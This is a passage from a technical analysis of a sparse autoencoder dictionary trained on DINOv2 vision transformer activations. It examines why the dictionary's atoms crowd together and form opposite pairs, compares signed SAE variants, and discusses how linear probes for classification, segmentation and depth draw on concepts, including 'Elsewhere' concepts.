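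### Do the atoms follow the variance of the activations?

Fel and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which they did not test. The activations may vary more along some directions, and the SAE may place more atoms there because this reduces the squared error more. If one group of concepts produces activations of length 10 and another produces activations of length 1, an error of 10% adds 1 to the squared error in the first group and 0.01 in the second. If both groups are equally common, an atom that removes such an error reduces the total 100 times as much in the first group.

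Measurements on other vision models and on DINOv2 itself show that activations can vary very unevenly. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, computed the effective rank of the patch tokens within each image at the last layer. The medians were:

| Model | Small (384 dimensions) | Base (768 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
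| DINOv2 | 13.5 | 20.1 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 8.7 | 13.9 |
| DINOv3 | 4.0 | 6.6 |

Fel and colleagues used a Base model with registers. The DINOv3 patches had the lowest rank, but a linear probe on the Small DINOv3 was better at labelling image regions than one on DINOv2, scoring 78.5% compared with 70.8%. Parodi and colleagues do not attribute DINOv3's lower rank to any single change, because it also differs in patch size, position encoding and training.

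These figures cannot confirm the explanation because they describe one image at a time. If each image varied along its own 14 directions, a large collection could still fill all 768 dimensions. The rank is computed from the dot products between patches, so a component shared by every patch in the image also lowers it unless the average is subtracted first.

Kapil and Upla instead pooled tokens across images. They trained a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet categories for 100 epochs. After each epoch, they measured all 197 tokens from each of the same 1,000 validation images, giving 197,000 activations. In nearly every layer, the effective rank rose during training and the share of variance along the top direction fell. The class token after the last layer changed most. Training therefore does not always concentrate variance in fewer dimensions, although this was one small network trained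 on a different task from DINOv2's.

A direct test would compare the singular values of the DINOv2 dictionary with the variance of the activations used to train it. If the two fell at similar rates, the reconstruction loss would be enough to explain the uneven spread.

### A shared direction across vision models

Atoms could also point in similar directions because all activations share a component, like the one Brzozowski and Chung found in DINOv2 activations. Averaging centroids to form an atom keeps this component but partly cancels the differences between the centroids. Atoms made from the centroids of their rabbit photographs would typically have cosines of 0.3 or more with each other. Most pairs in the 32,000-atom dictionary are only weakly correlated, so a shared component that strong is unlikely there.

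Vision models differ widely in how evenly their directions are spread. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, measured the mean cosine in each layer of four vision transformers on ImageNet. BEiT and DeiT had a significant shared direction in at least some layers, while MiT was close to isotropic and the original ViT had a low mean cosine throughout. Most of the convolutional networks they tested were also isotropic. ResNet-50 was the exception, though its anisotropy weakened in deeper layers. Batch normalization subtracts an average, which could remove a shared direction in the convolutional networks that use it, but ConvNeXt was isotropic without it.

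The follow-up, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), attributes anisotropy to the attention mechanism. Adding a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block made its attention sharper, so that it focused on fewer tokens. In a language model, the vectors that determine attention also drifted in parallel directions during training as attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues could not repeat this analysis on vision models because they had no versions saved partway through training. However, the image models MiT and ViT use self-attention and have little anisotropy of this kind.

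The two versions also differ on whether a common drift explains the anisotropy. Both report a test of whether layers with a higher mean cosine also have a longer average activation. According to the 2023 version, drift can explain the anisotropy of some convolutional networks but not of vision transformers, while the 2024 version reports the reverse. The test cannot settle this in either version. By the formula for the mean cosine, any clearly positive value requires the activations to share a direction once they are scaled to length 1. The length of the unscaled average also depends on the size of the activations, so doubling every activation in a layer doubles it without changing any cosine.

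Subtracting the average removes a shared direction but makes the mean cosine much less informative. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, measured the similarity of tokens after this step. It stayed near zero for 6 layers in a Small model, 12 in a Base model and 14 in a Large one, and rose towards the end of the network. In the Base and Large models it was −0.005 just after the position encodings were added. This is the lowest possible value for the 196 patches of a standard image, because the average cosine between n different vectors cannot fall below −1/(n − 1). Centred vectors of equal length always reach this minimum, however few dimensions they vary along. The near-zero values therefore do not show that the tokens are evenly spread, although the later rise does show that their arrangement changed.

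### Rescaling by the last LayerNorm

Fel and colleagues also speculate that the model's last LayerNorm may be a source of the uneven variance. LayerNorm first shifts and rescales the numbers in each token so that they have an average of 0 and a fixed spread, which places all tokens on a sphere. It then multiplies each of the 768 coordinates by its own learned factor and adds a learned constant. Unequal factors stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the constants move its centre.

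Stretching some coordinates more than others changes the angles between directions. In two dimensions, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. The same factor turns (1, 1) and (−1, 1), also at right angles, into a pair with a cosine of −0.8. Stretching can therefore widen both tails of the cosine distribution. It could also raise the Hoyer scores slightly, because coordinates with large factors would be large in most atoms.

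Fel and colleagues propose that the stretched regions curve more strongly and need more atoms to cover them. This is easy to check in part, because the learned factors come with the model. One could divide these factors out of the activations, retrain the dictionary, and measure how much of the crowding remains.

### Register-only concepts and mixed token types

The dictionary covers patch tokens, registers and the class token, which may occupy different parts of the space. To find concepts specific to one type of token, Fel and colleagues averaged each atom's code at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images, then computed the entropy of the resulting profile. An atom equally active at every position has an entropy of log 261, or 5.6. One equally active on only the four registers has an entropy of 1.4, and one active on a single token has 0.

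Most atoms had high entropy. The low-entropy ones included atoms for areas of the image such as the left side or the bottom, the hundreds of register-only concepts, and the single cls-only concept. The register-only concepts respond to lighting, motion blur, reflections through water or glass, artistic distortion and wide-angle warping. This variety suggests that they do more than mark a token's position. The cls-only concept is active on the class token in every image and is closely tied to that token's position embedding, so it appears to identify the token rather than describe the image.

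A rough calculation shows how much crowding the register-only concepts could cause. If there were 500 of them, all with cosines of 0.9 to one another, they would form about 125,000 close pairs, only 0.02% of all pairs in the dictionary. Those pairs would be enough to fill the far tail, where a random set has almost none. The group would also add one singular value of about 21, compared with 6.5 for evenly spread directions. But it could not flatten the central peak or make the whole curve fall. The real register-only concepts are also so varied that they may not be close to one another at all.

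Special tokens can have more influence because their vectors are longer. *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) studied the outlier tokens in the largest DINOv2 model without registers, using 500 ImageNet images. The outliers had an average length of 434, compared with 57.6 for ordinary patches. Within an image, the average angle was 72.8 degrees between patches but only 3.1 degrees between outliers. The average outlier direction differed by 5.5 degrees between images.

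If 2% of tokens are outliers, as Darcet and colleagues found, these lengths imply that the outliers account for more than half of the total squared length of the activations, nearly all of it along one direction. The outliers would barely change the mean cosine, because only 0.04% of random pairs consist of two outliers. But reconstructing the outliers well would greatly reduce the squared error that an SAE is trained to minimize.

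Because outliers all point in nearly the same direction, Wang and colleagues conclude that they contain almost no information about the image. This conflicts with Darcet and colleagues' finding that a single outlier can be used to identify aircraft. The outliers' lengths could reconcile the two results. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart still differ by about 42, nearly three quarters of the length of an ordinary patch vector, and that difference is large enough to carry plenty of image-specific information.

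DINOv2 Base has no such outliers, so they cannot explain the crowding in its dictionary. Its registers might explain it instead, since the class token and registers have higher average codes than the patches. Training one dictionary on patches alone and another on registers alone would show whether the crowding comes from mixing them or is already present among the patches.

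## Why do some directions come in opposite pairs?

The simplest explanation for opposite pairs is that most SAEs cannot produce negative codes. If a property varies in both directions along one line, such an SAE needs two atoms for it, one pointing each way. Alternatively, the model may store two unrelated concepts on the same line because they rarely occur together. The published examples from DINOv2 look like opposite values of one property, but it is unclear how typical they are.

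### The pairs in the DINOv2 dictionary

Fel and colleagues describe the number of antipodal pairs as small but significant. Their examples of opposed patterns are vertical and horizontal lines, white and black shirts, and left and right. Alongside these examples, they give no count of the pairs, no cosine below which two directions count as a pair, and no figure for the share of pairs with opposed meanings.

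When they introduce their results, they list the pairs among the observations compatible with sparse linear coding, because a cosine near −1 can reflect two poles of one feature. Later they list the pairs among the observations that fit it poorly. If each pair is one signed property, a single atom with a signed code could replace it, which would remove the dictionary's most extreme cosines. If the two atoms stand for separate concepts, the pair is a real departure from near-orthogonality.

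The names of the examples can also mislead. Suppose the white-shirt atom were the sum of a "shirt" part s and a "white" part w, and the black-shirt atom were s − w, with s and w at right angles. Their cosine would be

(‖s‖² − ‖w‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖w‖²).

The cosine between the two atoms is 0 if the shared part s and the opposing part w have the same length, −0.8 if w is three times as long as s, and −0.98 if it is ten times as long. Two atoms with a cosine near −1 therefore have almost no shared component, even for "shirt". They may represent only the difference in brightness, while other atoms represent the shirt. The encoder weights could still make the pair activate only on shirts.

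The same formula applies when all activations share a component. A mean cosine of 0.3, as in Brzozowski and Chung's rabbit photographs, means that the shared component makes up roughly 30% of the squared length. Two atoms with that component and otherwise opposite directions would have a cosine of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Pairs with cosines near −1 therefore suggest that Fel and colleagues subtracted the average first, or that the average was small.

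### Can chance produce them?

Chance cannot produce a cosine near −1 among evenly spread directions. For 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected numbers of pairs are:

| Cosine at or below | Expected number of pairs |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | about 6 |
| −0.3 | about 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| −0.5 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| −0.9 | about 2 × 10⁻²⁷⁰ |

However, the DINOv2 atoms are not evenly spread, and opposite pairs are much more likely in fewer dimensions. If the 32,000 atoms lay in 50 dimensions, the expected number of pairs at or below −0.9 would be less than one billionth. In 20 dimensions, it would be about 7. In two dimensions, 14% of random pairs would fall in that range. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation only for groups of atoms that occupy very few dimensions.

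### One signed property, two atoms

Suppose a model represents the brightness of a shirt as an amount along a direction d of length 1. After subtracting the average, a white patch has an amount of 2, a grey patch 0 and a black patch −2. An SAE with non-negative codes gives these results:

| Patch | Activation | Code with atom d only | Squared error | Codes with atoms d and −d | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
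| White | 2d | 2 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 |
| Grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Black | −2d | 0 | 4 | 0 and 2 | 0 |

A single atom cannot represent the black patch, because that would take a code of −2. With two opposite atoms, any signed amount α splits into two non-negative codes:

α = max(α, 0) − max(−α, 0).

This is sign splitting. PCA does not need it, because its codes can be negative.

The two atoms end up almost exactly opposite because any tilt leaves an error. If the other atom had a cosine of −0.9 with d, the best code for the black patch would be 1.8, and the squared error would be 4 − 1.8² = 0.76. Training can reduce this error by turning the atom until it points along −d.

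Many SAEs also have a decoder bias, a fixed vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. A bias of −2d allows a solution with one atom, in which black patches need 0 units of d, grey patches 2, and white patches 4. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out which solution is better for an SAE with an L1 penalty. When the penalty is small, the reconstruction is almost perfect and the best dictionary is the one with the smallest codes. The best bias is then the median of the property.

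Two sets of ten patches show the difference:

| Patches | Sum of codes with one atom and a bias of −2d | Sum of codes with two atoms and no bias | Better solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 black, 4 grey, 3 white | 20 | 12 | two atoms |
| 6 black, 2 grey, 2 white | 12 | 16 | one atom |

In the set with six black patches, the median is at the black end of the range, so every other patch lies on one side of it. In general, a property gets one atom if it differs from its extreme value less than half the time, and an opposite pair if it differs more often. Dorrell confirmed this threshold in simulations. He also showed that more than two atoms never help with a single dimension, even if a small cluster of tokens has unusually high values.

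The theory assumes an ideal encoder and an L1 penalty, whereas the DINOv2 dictionary uses BatchTopK. Fel and colleagues' formula for the dictionary, a = zD, also has no bias term, so the zero point stays at the origin. A property with values on both sides of the origin therefore needs two atoms, however rare the property is.

### How vertical and horizontal can be opposites

White and black are natural opposites, but vertical and horizontal lines are only 90 degrees apart. They can still lie at opposite ends of an axis, because the orientation of a line repeats every 180 degrees. A line at 0 degrees looks the same as one at 180 degrees, so a useful code gives both the same value. One such code doubles the angle θ and represents the line as (cos 2θ, sin 2θ):

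| Line | Angle | Code | Cosine with horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0° | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Rising diagonal | 45° | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Vertical | 90° | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Falling diagonal | 135° | (0, −1) | 0 |

This only illustrates how the pair could arise, and DINOv2 may represent orientation differently. If the model does use a code of this kind, the dictionary should also contain an opposite pair for the two diagonals, at right angles to the vertical–horizontal pair. Orientation would then be a two-dimensional feature, with the vertical–horizontal axis as one line through it.

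### Two unrelated concepts on one line

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also produced opposite pairs, although their artificial features had no opposed meanings. The networks paired these features because they were rarely present together.

Suppose a model stores "tractor" along d and "lace" along −d, and reads each concept with a dot product followed by ReLU:

| Patch | Activation | Tractor reading | Lace reading |
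|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units of tractor | 3d | 3 | 0 |
| 2 units of lace | −2d | 0 | 2 |
| Both | d | 1 | 0 |

The readings are correct whenever only one concept is present, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. They fail when both concepts are present, which is uncommon if both are rare and unrelated.

At most 1,536 directions, two for each dimension, can fit in 768 dimensions without any two having a positive cosine. In a model with 32,000 concept directions, some must have positive cosines with each other, so opposite pairs can be only part of how the model fits them all in.

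### Telling the two causes apart

A signed axis and a line shared by unrelated concepts lead to different predictions:

| Observation | Signed axis | Shared line |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the two atoms | opposed values of one property | unrelated |
| Small values near zero | intermediate cases, such as grey shirts | weak traces of one concept or the other |
| Frequency | can be high | both concepts are rare |
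| Patch with both | an average, such as a grey value for black and white stripes | at least one concept disappears |
| Moving an activation from one end to the other | turns white into black | replaces one concept with an unrelated one |

The codes Z alone cannot show why a pair exists. Equal amounts of d and −d cancel out, so activating both atoms on the same token does not help an SAE, whatever the cause of the pair. In the example above, a patch with both a tractor and lace activates only the tractor atom. Researchers would need to use labels to count how often the two concepts occur together in the images, or build collages that contain both.

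Judgements about whether two directions have opposite meanings also need a control, because people can find a contrast between almost any two sets of pictures, especially if they expect one. A fair test would mix the antipodal pairs with random pairs and ask judges which pairs have opposite meanings, without telling them which are antipodal.

### Dense pairs in language models

The best measurements of opposite pairs come from language models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies dense latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Dense latents are SAE units active on more than 10% of tokens.

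They gave each latent i an antipodality score:

score of i = maximum over all other latents j of [cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(atom i, atom j)].

If a latent has a partner with a cosine of −0.95 between their encoder weights and −0.98 between their atoms, its score is at least 0.93. If the atoms are opposite but the encoder weights are unrelated, the product of the two cosines is near 0. The score therefore depends on both the direction that activates a latent and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

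Most dense latents had high scores, and the majority of those active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern was the same in GPT-2 and in another layer of Gemma, and for both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. It also agrees with Dorrell's result that a property needs two atoms if it is active more than half the time.

To test whether the dense latents come from the SAE or the model, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. This is good evidence that the model's activations contain signals that are active most of the time, but it does not show that the model treats the two ends of a line as separate concepts. The model could represent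 a single line that the SAE splits into two atoms because its codes are non-negative.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Several tracked the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or text, and one pair tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token. Another pair pointed along the direction of greatest variance but had no obvious meaning.

Some pairs seemed to change meaning between texts. In one text, the two ends of a pair corresponded to facts about casinos and to looking for a buyer; in another, they corresponded to healthcare and to a press conference. To test such pairs, Sun and colleagues removed the pair's line from the activations, then added one end of it while the model continued the text. Another language model judged which end the continuation matched by comparing it with passages that had activated each latent. For the 11 most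 successful pairs, the match was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such lines represent the current topic in each text. If so, these pairs don't represent a fixed signed property or two fixed concepts that share a line.

Opposite directions and opposite meanings often don't match in other SAEs for Gemma 2 2B either. In one pair of atoms with a cosine of −0.99, one automatic label refers to the word "Great" in titles and the other to questions about measurements. Conversely, 20 pairs of features with opposite labels had cosines close to those of random pairs. The labels may explain part of this mismatch, because an automatic label cannot describe a latent whose meaning depends on the text. Antonyms also share much of their meaning. If "happy" and "sad" both contain an "emotion"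 part equal in length to the part that separates them, the formula for the two shirts gives a cosine of 0.

### SAEs with signed codes

If non-negative codes cause the pairs, allowing negative codes should remove them. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) proposed AbsTopK, an SAE that keeps the k codes with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the codes are 2.8, 1.9 and −3.1 and k = 2, TopK keeps 2.8 and 1.9, while AbsTopK keeps 2.8 and −3.1. A single atom can then represent both ends of an axis. In one example, a feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

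Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately in most settings. It also did better on a test that removes a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, from a classifier. In one layer of the Qwen3-4B model, it scored 0.35 on this test, compared with 0.26 for TopK and 0.28 for JumpReLU. There were exceptions, although the paper says AbsTopK outperformed the others across all the tasks. In a different layer of the same model, for example, AbsTopK scored 0.81 on a probing test, while TopK scored 0.84.

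A signed SAE with c atoms can use 2c directions, just like an ordinary SAE with 2c atoms arranged in opposite pairs. Better reconstruction by the signed SAE therefore does not show that the model's concepts are bidirectional. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary SAE of twice the width.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) compares a signed SAE of 16,384 atoms with an ordinary gated SAE of 32,768 atoms, in three places in each of two language models. The signed SAE's activation function, Bi-Jump-ReLU, has a learned threshold on each side of zero. Scores between the thresholds become zero, while those outside keep their sign. With thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 and no further scaling, scores of 2, 0.3 and −3 become 2, 0 and −3. With 64 active latents per token, the difference in R² between the two SAEs ranged from −0.008 to +0.022, so the signed SAE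 was about as accurate with half the atoms.

However, many atoms in the wider SAE were dead, meaning they were almost never active. In one comparison on Pythia-1B, 73% of its atoms were dead, compared with 0.4% in the signed SAE, leaving about 8,800 working atoms in the wider SAE and 16,300 in the signed one. The signed SAE made better use of its atoms, but in that case it was not matching an SAE with twice as many working atoms. Compared with an ordinary SAE of the same width, it reconstructed one type of activation better, with an R² 0.013 to 0.017 higher, and did equally well or slightly worse on the others.

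In a blinded audit by Wieciech and colleagues, judges rarely found an opposition they could name between the two sides of a signed latent, or between nearly opposite latents in ordinary SAEs. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that signed codes mainly save capacity. But in interventions, changing the sign of one signed latent moved the model's behaviour in opposite directions, while using a pair of "opposite" ordinary latents did not. The two ends of a line can therefore have opposite effects on a model without having obviously opposite meanings.

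Neither group tested a vision model, so their results do not show that the DINOv2 examples are exceptional. Opposed visual properties such as light and dark may be easier to recognize than opposed properties of text. But the audit is a reason not to assume that most pairs in the DINOv2 dictionary are as clear as the published examples.

Signed codes would probably save little space in that dictionary. If a share p of the atoms in an ordinary SAE belongs to opposite pairs, merging each pair into one atom reduces the total by a share p/2. For example, merging 300 pairs in a dictionary of 32,000 atoms would save only about 1%. Retraining with signed codes would still show how many pairs merge, but not what causes the pairs, because a signed atom could also have "tractor" at one end and "lace" at the other.

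### Position as a test case

Image position is a good test case because its two coordinates are naturally signed and researchers know the true value for every patch. In the DINOv2 dictionary, Fel and colleagues found three atoms that were weakly active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Most other atoms are active on far fewer tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest that language models keep positional information in a fixed direction because it is always relevant, and the same may be true of image patches.

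Fel and colleagues also studied position without the dictionary, by training a linear decoder at each layer to identify a token's position. They stacked the decoder's weight vectors for the 256 patch positions into a 256 × 768 matrix. In the early layers, this matrix had a high rank, and the decoder identified the exact patch almost perfectly. The rank fell steadily with depth, to about two in the final layers. Exact decoding worked up to layer 8 of 12, after which its accuracy collapsed, but the decoder could still identify the class token and the registers at the end of the network.

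They compare this change to two kinds of coding in the brain. Place cells each respond to one location. In axis coding, one dimension gives the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical. A model can lose the exact patch but keep the rough position. Suppose, for example, that the 16 columns of patches lie 1 unit apart along an axis, from −7.5 to 7.5. If the rest of a patch's content shifts its value on that axis by about 2 units, the decoder will often confuse neighbouring columns but almost never the left and right edges, which are 15 units apart.

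The rank describes the decoder's weights, not the activations. Once a decoder performs poorly, its weights may no longer reflect how the model represents position. Averaging the activations at each position over many images would give an independent check. Even if the plane is real, position is not the main source of variation within an image, since it corresponds to roughly the third to fifth principal components.

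A plane with signed coordinates would seem to need four atoms with non-negative codes: left, right, top and bottom. Fel and colleagues found no dense atom for the top. There are at least two possible reasons:

- Left and right are exact opposites, and sparser atoms represent the top. Fel and colleagues did find other atoms that are active only in certain areas of the image.
- The three atoms are about 120 degrees apart, for example left (−0.87, 0.5), right (0.87, 0.5) and bottom (0, −1). Adding left and right then gives (0, 1), which is the top, and non-negative amounts of the three atoms can reach every point in the plane.

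In the 120-degree arrangement, each cosine is −0.5, so there is no antipodal pair. The cosines between the three dense atoms would show which arrangement is closer to the truth. Fel and colleagues give left and right as an example of opposed features, but do not say whether these two are dense atoms. Chance is also harder to rule out here, because random directions in a plane are often nearly opposite.

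Another check would be to plot the average dot product between patch activations and the left atom for each column of patches. If left and right form a signed axis, this average should fall steadily from left to right and cross zero near the middle, while the average for the right atom should rise steadily and also cross zero near the middle.

### Searching and clustering by cosine

Fel and colleagues warn that analyses based on cosine similarity can mistake opposite ends of one axis for unrelated features. Suppose a researcher looks for atoms related to "white shirt" and obtains these invented cosines:

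| Atom | Cosine | Rank by cosine | Rank by absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cloth | 0.60 | 1 | 2 |
| Tractor | 0.02 | 2 | 3 |
| Black shirt | −0.97 | 3 | 1 |

An ordinary search for directions similar to "white shirt" ranks "black shirt" below "tractor", even though "black shirt" lies on almost the same line as "white shirt", pointing the other way. Clustering methods that use distance also treat opposite atoms as further apart than unrelated ones, because two opposite vectors of length 1 are 2 apart, while two at right angles are only 1.41 apart. If two opposite atoms do end up in the same cluster, their average is close to zero and represents neither of them.

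The absolute cosine solves this by ignoring which way each atom points along its line. But it would also group "tractor" with "lace" if their atoms lay on the same line, so a high absolute cosine only identifies candidate pairs. Also comparing the encoder weights, as the antipodality score does, would exclude pairs whose atoms are opposite but respond to unrelated inputs. Image search usually needs to keep the sign, because someone looking for white shirts does not want black ones.

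## Which concepts do different tasks use?

Fel and colleagues combined the dictionary with three linear probes on DINOv2 to find which concepts each task depends on, since the angles between atoms do not show this. One probe classifies images, one segments them by giving each patch a category, and one estimates depth. The probes rely on largely different concepts. The measure behind this result is sound for linear probes, but some of the concept labels, especially "learned negation", have weaker support.

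### Measuring a concept's contribution

A linear probe computes its scores as

Y = AWᵀ,

where each row of W holds the weights for one output, such as "rabbit". Replacing the activations A with their reconstruction ZD gives

Y ≈ (ZD)Wᵀ = Z(DWᵀ).

DWᵀ has one row per concept and one column per output. Each entry is the dot product of an atom with an output's weights, which is the concept's alignment with that output. On a single token, a concept adds its code times its alignment to the score. The average over many tokens is

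contribution of concept i to output j = mean code of i × (atom i · weights of output j).

Suppose a probe has the weights (2, −1) for "rabbit" and (−1, 1) for "fox", and the dictionary has three atoms:

| Concept | Atom | Mean code | Alignment with rabbit | Alignment with fox | Contribution to rabbit | Contribution to fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit ear | (1, 0) | 2% of tokens × 5 = 0.10 | 2 | −1 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
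| Fox tail | (0, 1) | 1% of tokens × 5 = 0.05 | −1 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Grass | (0.6, 0.8) | 50% of tokens × 2 = 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Grass contributes most to both outputs because it is so common, even though it is only weakly aligned with them. But the rabbit ear does more to separate the two animals, since it raises the rabbit score by 0.30 more than the fox score, while grass raises it by 0.20 more. A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so only differences between scores affect its answer. The formula uses the scores rather than their differences, so a common concept can rank highly without helping the classifier much.

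The ranking also depends on the images. In a set of only rabbit photographs, the ear concept might be active on 20% of tokens. Its mean code would then be 1 and its contribution 2.0, five times that of grass.

Averaging also discards how a concept's code varies across tokens. A concept with a code of 1 on every token has the same mean code as one with a code of 100 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. If both have the same alignment, they get the same contribution, but the first concept adds the same amount to every token's score and so cannot help distinguish one token from another.

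### Why the readout has to be linear

In a linear probe, setting a concept's code to zero lowers the score by exactly that concept's contribution, whichever other concepts are active. Fel and colleagues note that, for a linear probe, several standard attribution methods, such as integrated gradients and occlusion, match this contribution up to a constant factor. They also cite an earlier theorem that this measure is optimal under common tests that delete or insert concepts.

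With a non-linear readout, the concepts' contributions may not sum to the score. Suppose a readout returns the smaller of two amounts, 3 units of "ear" and 2 units of "fur". The score is 2, and removing either concept reduces it to 0, so each seems to account for the whole score.

The DINOv2 depth probe scores 256 depth ranges, then normalizes the scores to produce one depth. Normalizing divides by a total, which is not a linear step, so the formula is exact for the 256 scores but not for the final depth. The classifier is linear, but its input joins the class token to the average of the patch tokens, so each concept has two alignments, one with the class token's weights and one with the patches' weights. The input does not include the registers, so register-only concepts cannot contribute to it directly.

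For all three probes, the formula also leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### What the three probes draw on

| Task | Training data for the probe | Outputs | Most important concepts | Basis for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | ImageNet-1k | 1,000 categories | objects, their parts, and "Elsewhere" concepts | activation maps and random masking |
| Segmentation | ADE20k, a set of labelled scenes | 150 categories | object boundaries | activation maps |
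| Depth | NYU Depth, a set of indoor scenes | 256 depth ranges | perspective, shadow and local frequency | five image manipulations and example images |

Classification uses the largest share of the dictionary, followed by segmentation and then depth. Fel and colleagues describe the overlap between tasks as often minimal. In a map of the atoms coloured by importance, the classification concepts are widely scattered, while the segmentation and depth concepts occupy more compact areas.

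They suggest that classification uses more concepts because its probe has a higher rank, meaning that its outputs depend on more independent directions. A probe that separates a thousand categories probably needs more concepts than one that estimates distance. But the number of outputs alone cannot explain the differences between tasks, because the depth probe has more outputs than the segmentation probe and uses fewer concepts. The depth probe's outputs are distance ranges on a single scale, so neighbouring ranges may have similar weights. Retraining the classification probe on 150 categories would show how much of its wider range of concepts comes from having more categories.

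### "Elsewhere" concepts

Some of the most important concepts for classification are active almost everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. In photographs of rabbits, for example, one is active on the grass and other surroundings but not on the rabbit. It is inactive when there is no rabbit, so it is not an ordinary background concept.

Fel and colleagues published examples for rabbits, foxes and cats, in which an "Elsewhere" concept is consistently among the three most important. In a blog post about the study, they say more generally that each ImageNet class tends to have two dominant concepts, one on the object and one elsewhere. They don't report how many classes fit this pattern.

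To test whether the concept depends on the object, they used a method called RISE:

1. Hide random parts of the image.
2. Run the model and the SAE on the masked image and record the concept's activation.
3. Repeat with new masks, using 8,000 forward passes for each explanation.
4. Score each location by the average activation over the masks that left it visible.

Suppose the concept has an activation of 2 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and the masks hide each area half the time. The rabbit's location scores 2. A background location scores 1, because the rabbit is hidden in half of the images that leave that location visible.

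The real maps had their highest scores on the animal, although the concept was active on its surroundings. This is good evidence that the animal causes the activation. Activation maps can therefore mislead. A map of this concept could suggest that the classifier relies on grass, when the grass tokens carry information about the rabbit.

### Learned negation or shared context?

Fel and colleagues interpret "Elsewhere" concepts as a logical relation, "not the object, but the object exists", and call them learned negations in their abstract. However, they mention another interpretation, "distributed off-object evidence", in a figure caption, and they say in an appendix to another version of the paper that they do not claim to identify concepts causally.

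Attention can explain why a concept is active away from the object that causes it. In a self-attention step, each token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. If rabbit patches have 20% of the weight in a grass patch's average, then 20% of what the grass patch receives comes from the rabbit. An atom for this component would be active on the grass, but would stop being active when a mask covers the rabbit. DINOv2's training may encourage this exchange, because one of its tasks is to predict the content of hidden patches from the visible ones.

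Concepts in other vision models can also be active away from the part of the image that causes them. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and traced each activation back to the image patches that caused it. A feature they labelled "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. The feature was active only when a frowning face was also present.

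Han and colleagues tested their method by adding patches back to a blank image. The patches identified as causes restored a feature's activation better than the patches where the feature was most active. The researchers also inspected 100 features at each layer by hand. Features that activated away from their cause were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, at about 14%. These judgements were subjective, and unlike "Elsewhere" concepts, the features could also be active at their cause. But the results show that activation far from the object does not require negation.

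If attention spreads information about the rabbit across the image, the rabbit's own patches should contain it too, so this spread doesn't explain why the atom doesn't activate on them. The SAE may represent the information in those patches with a different atom.

Suppose every token in a rabbit photograph contains 2 units of a context direction c, meaning "there is a rabbit in this image". Rabbit patches also contain 3 units of a direction r at right angles to c, for the animal's visible features. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both patches exactly:

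| Patch | Activation | Codes with atoms c and r | Codes with atoms c and m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2c | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Rabbit | 2c + 3r | 2 and 3 | 0 and 3.6 |

The atom m points along 2c + 3r, so it combines the context with the animal. The second dictionary needs one active atom on the rabbit patch instead of two, which is an advantage for an SAE that limits the number of active atoms. In that dictionary, atom c is active on the grass, inactive on the rabbit, and inactive when there is no rabbit, just like an "Elsewhere" concept. Yet the model's activations contain equal amounts of c on the grass and rabbit patches.

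An ordinary encoder can produce these codes. If its weights for atom c are c − ⅔r, the score is 2 on the grass and 2 − 2 = 0 on the rabbit. The negation is then in the SAE's encoder, not in DINOv2. The convex-hull constraint also favours the second dictionary here, because every weighted average of the two activations contains some c, so r alone could not be an atom without a correction.

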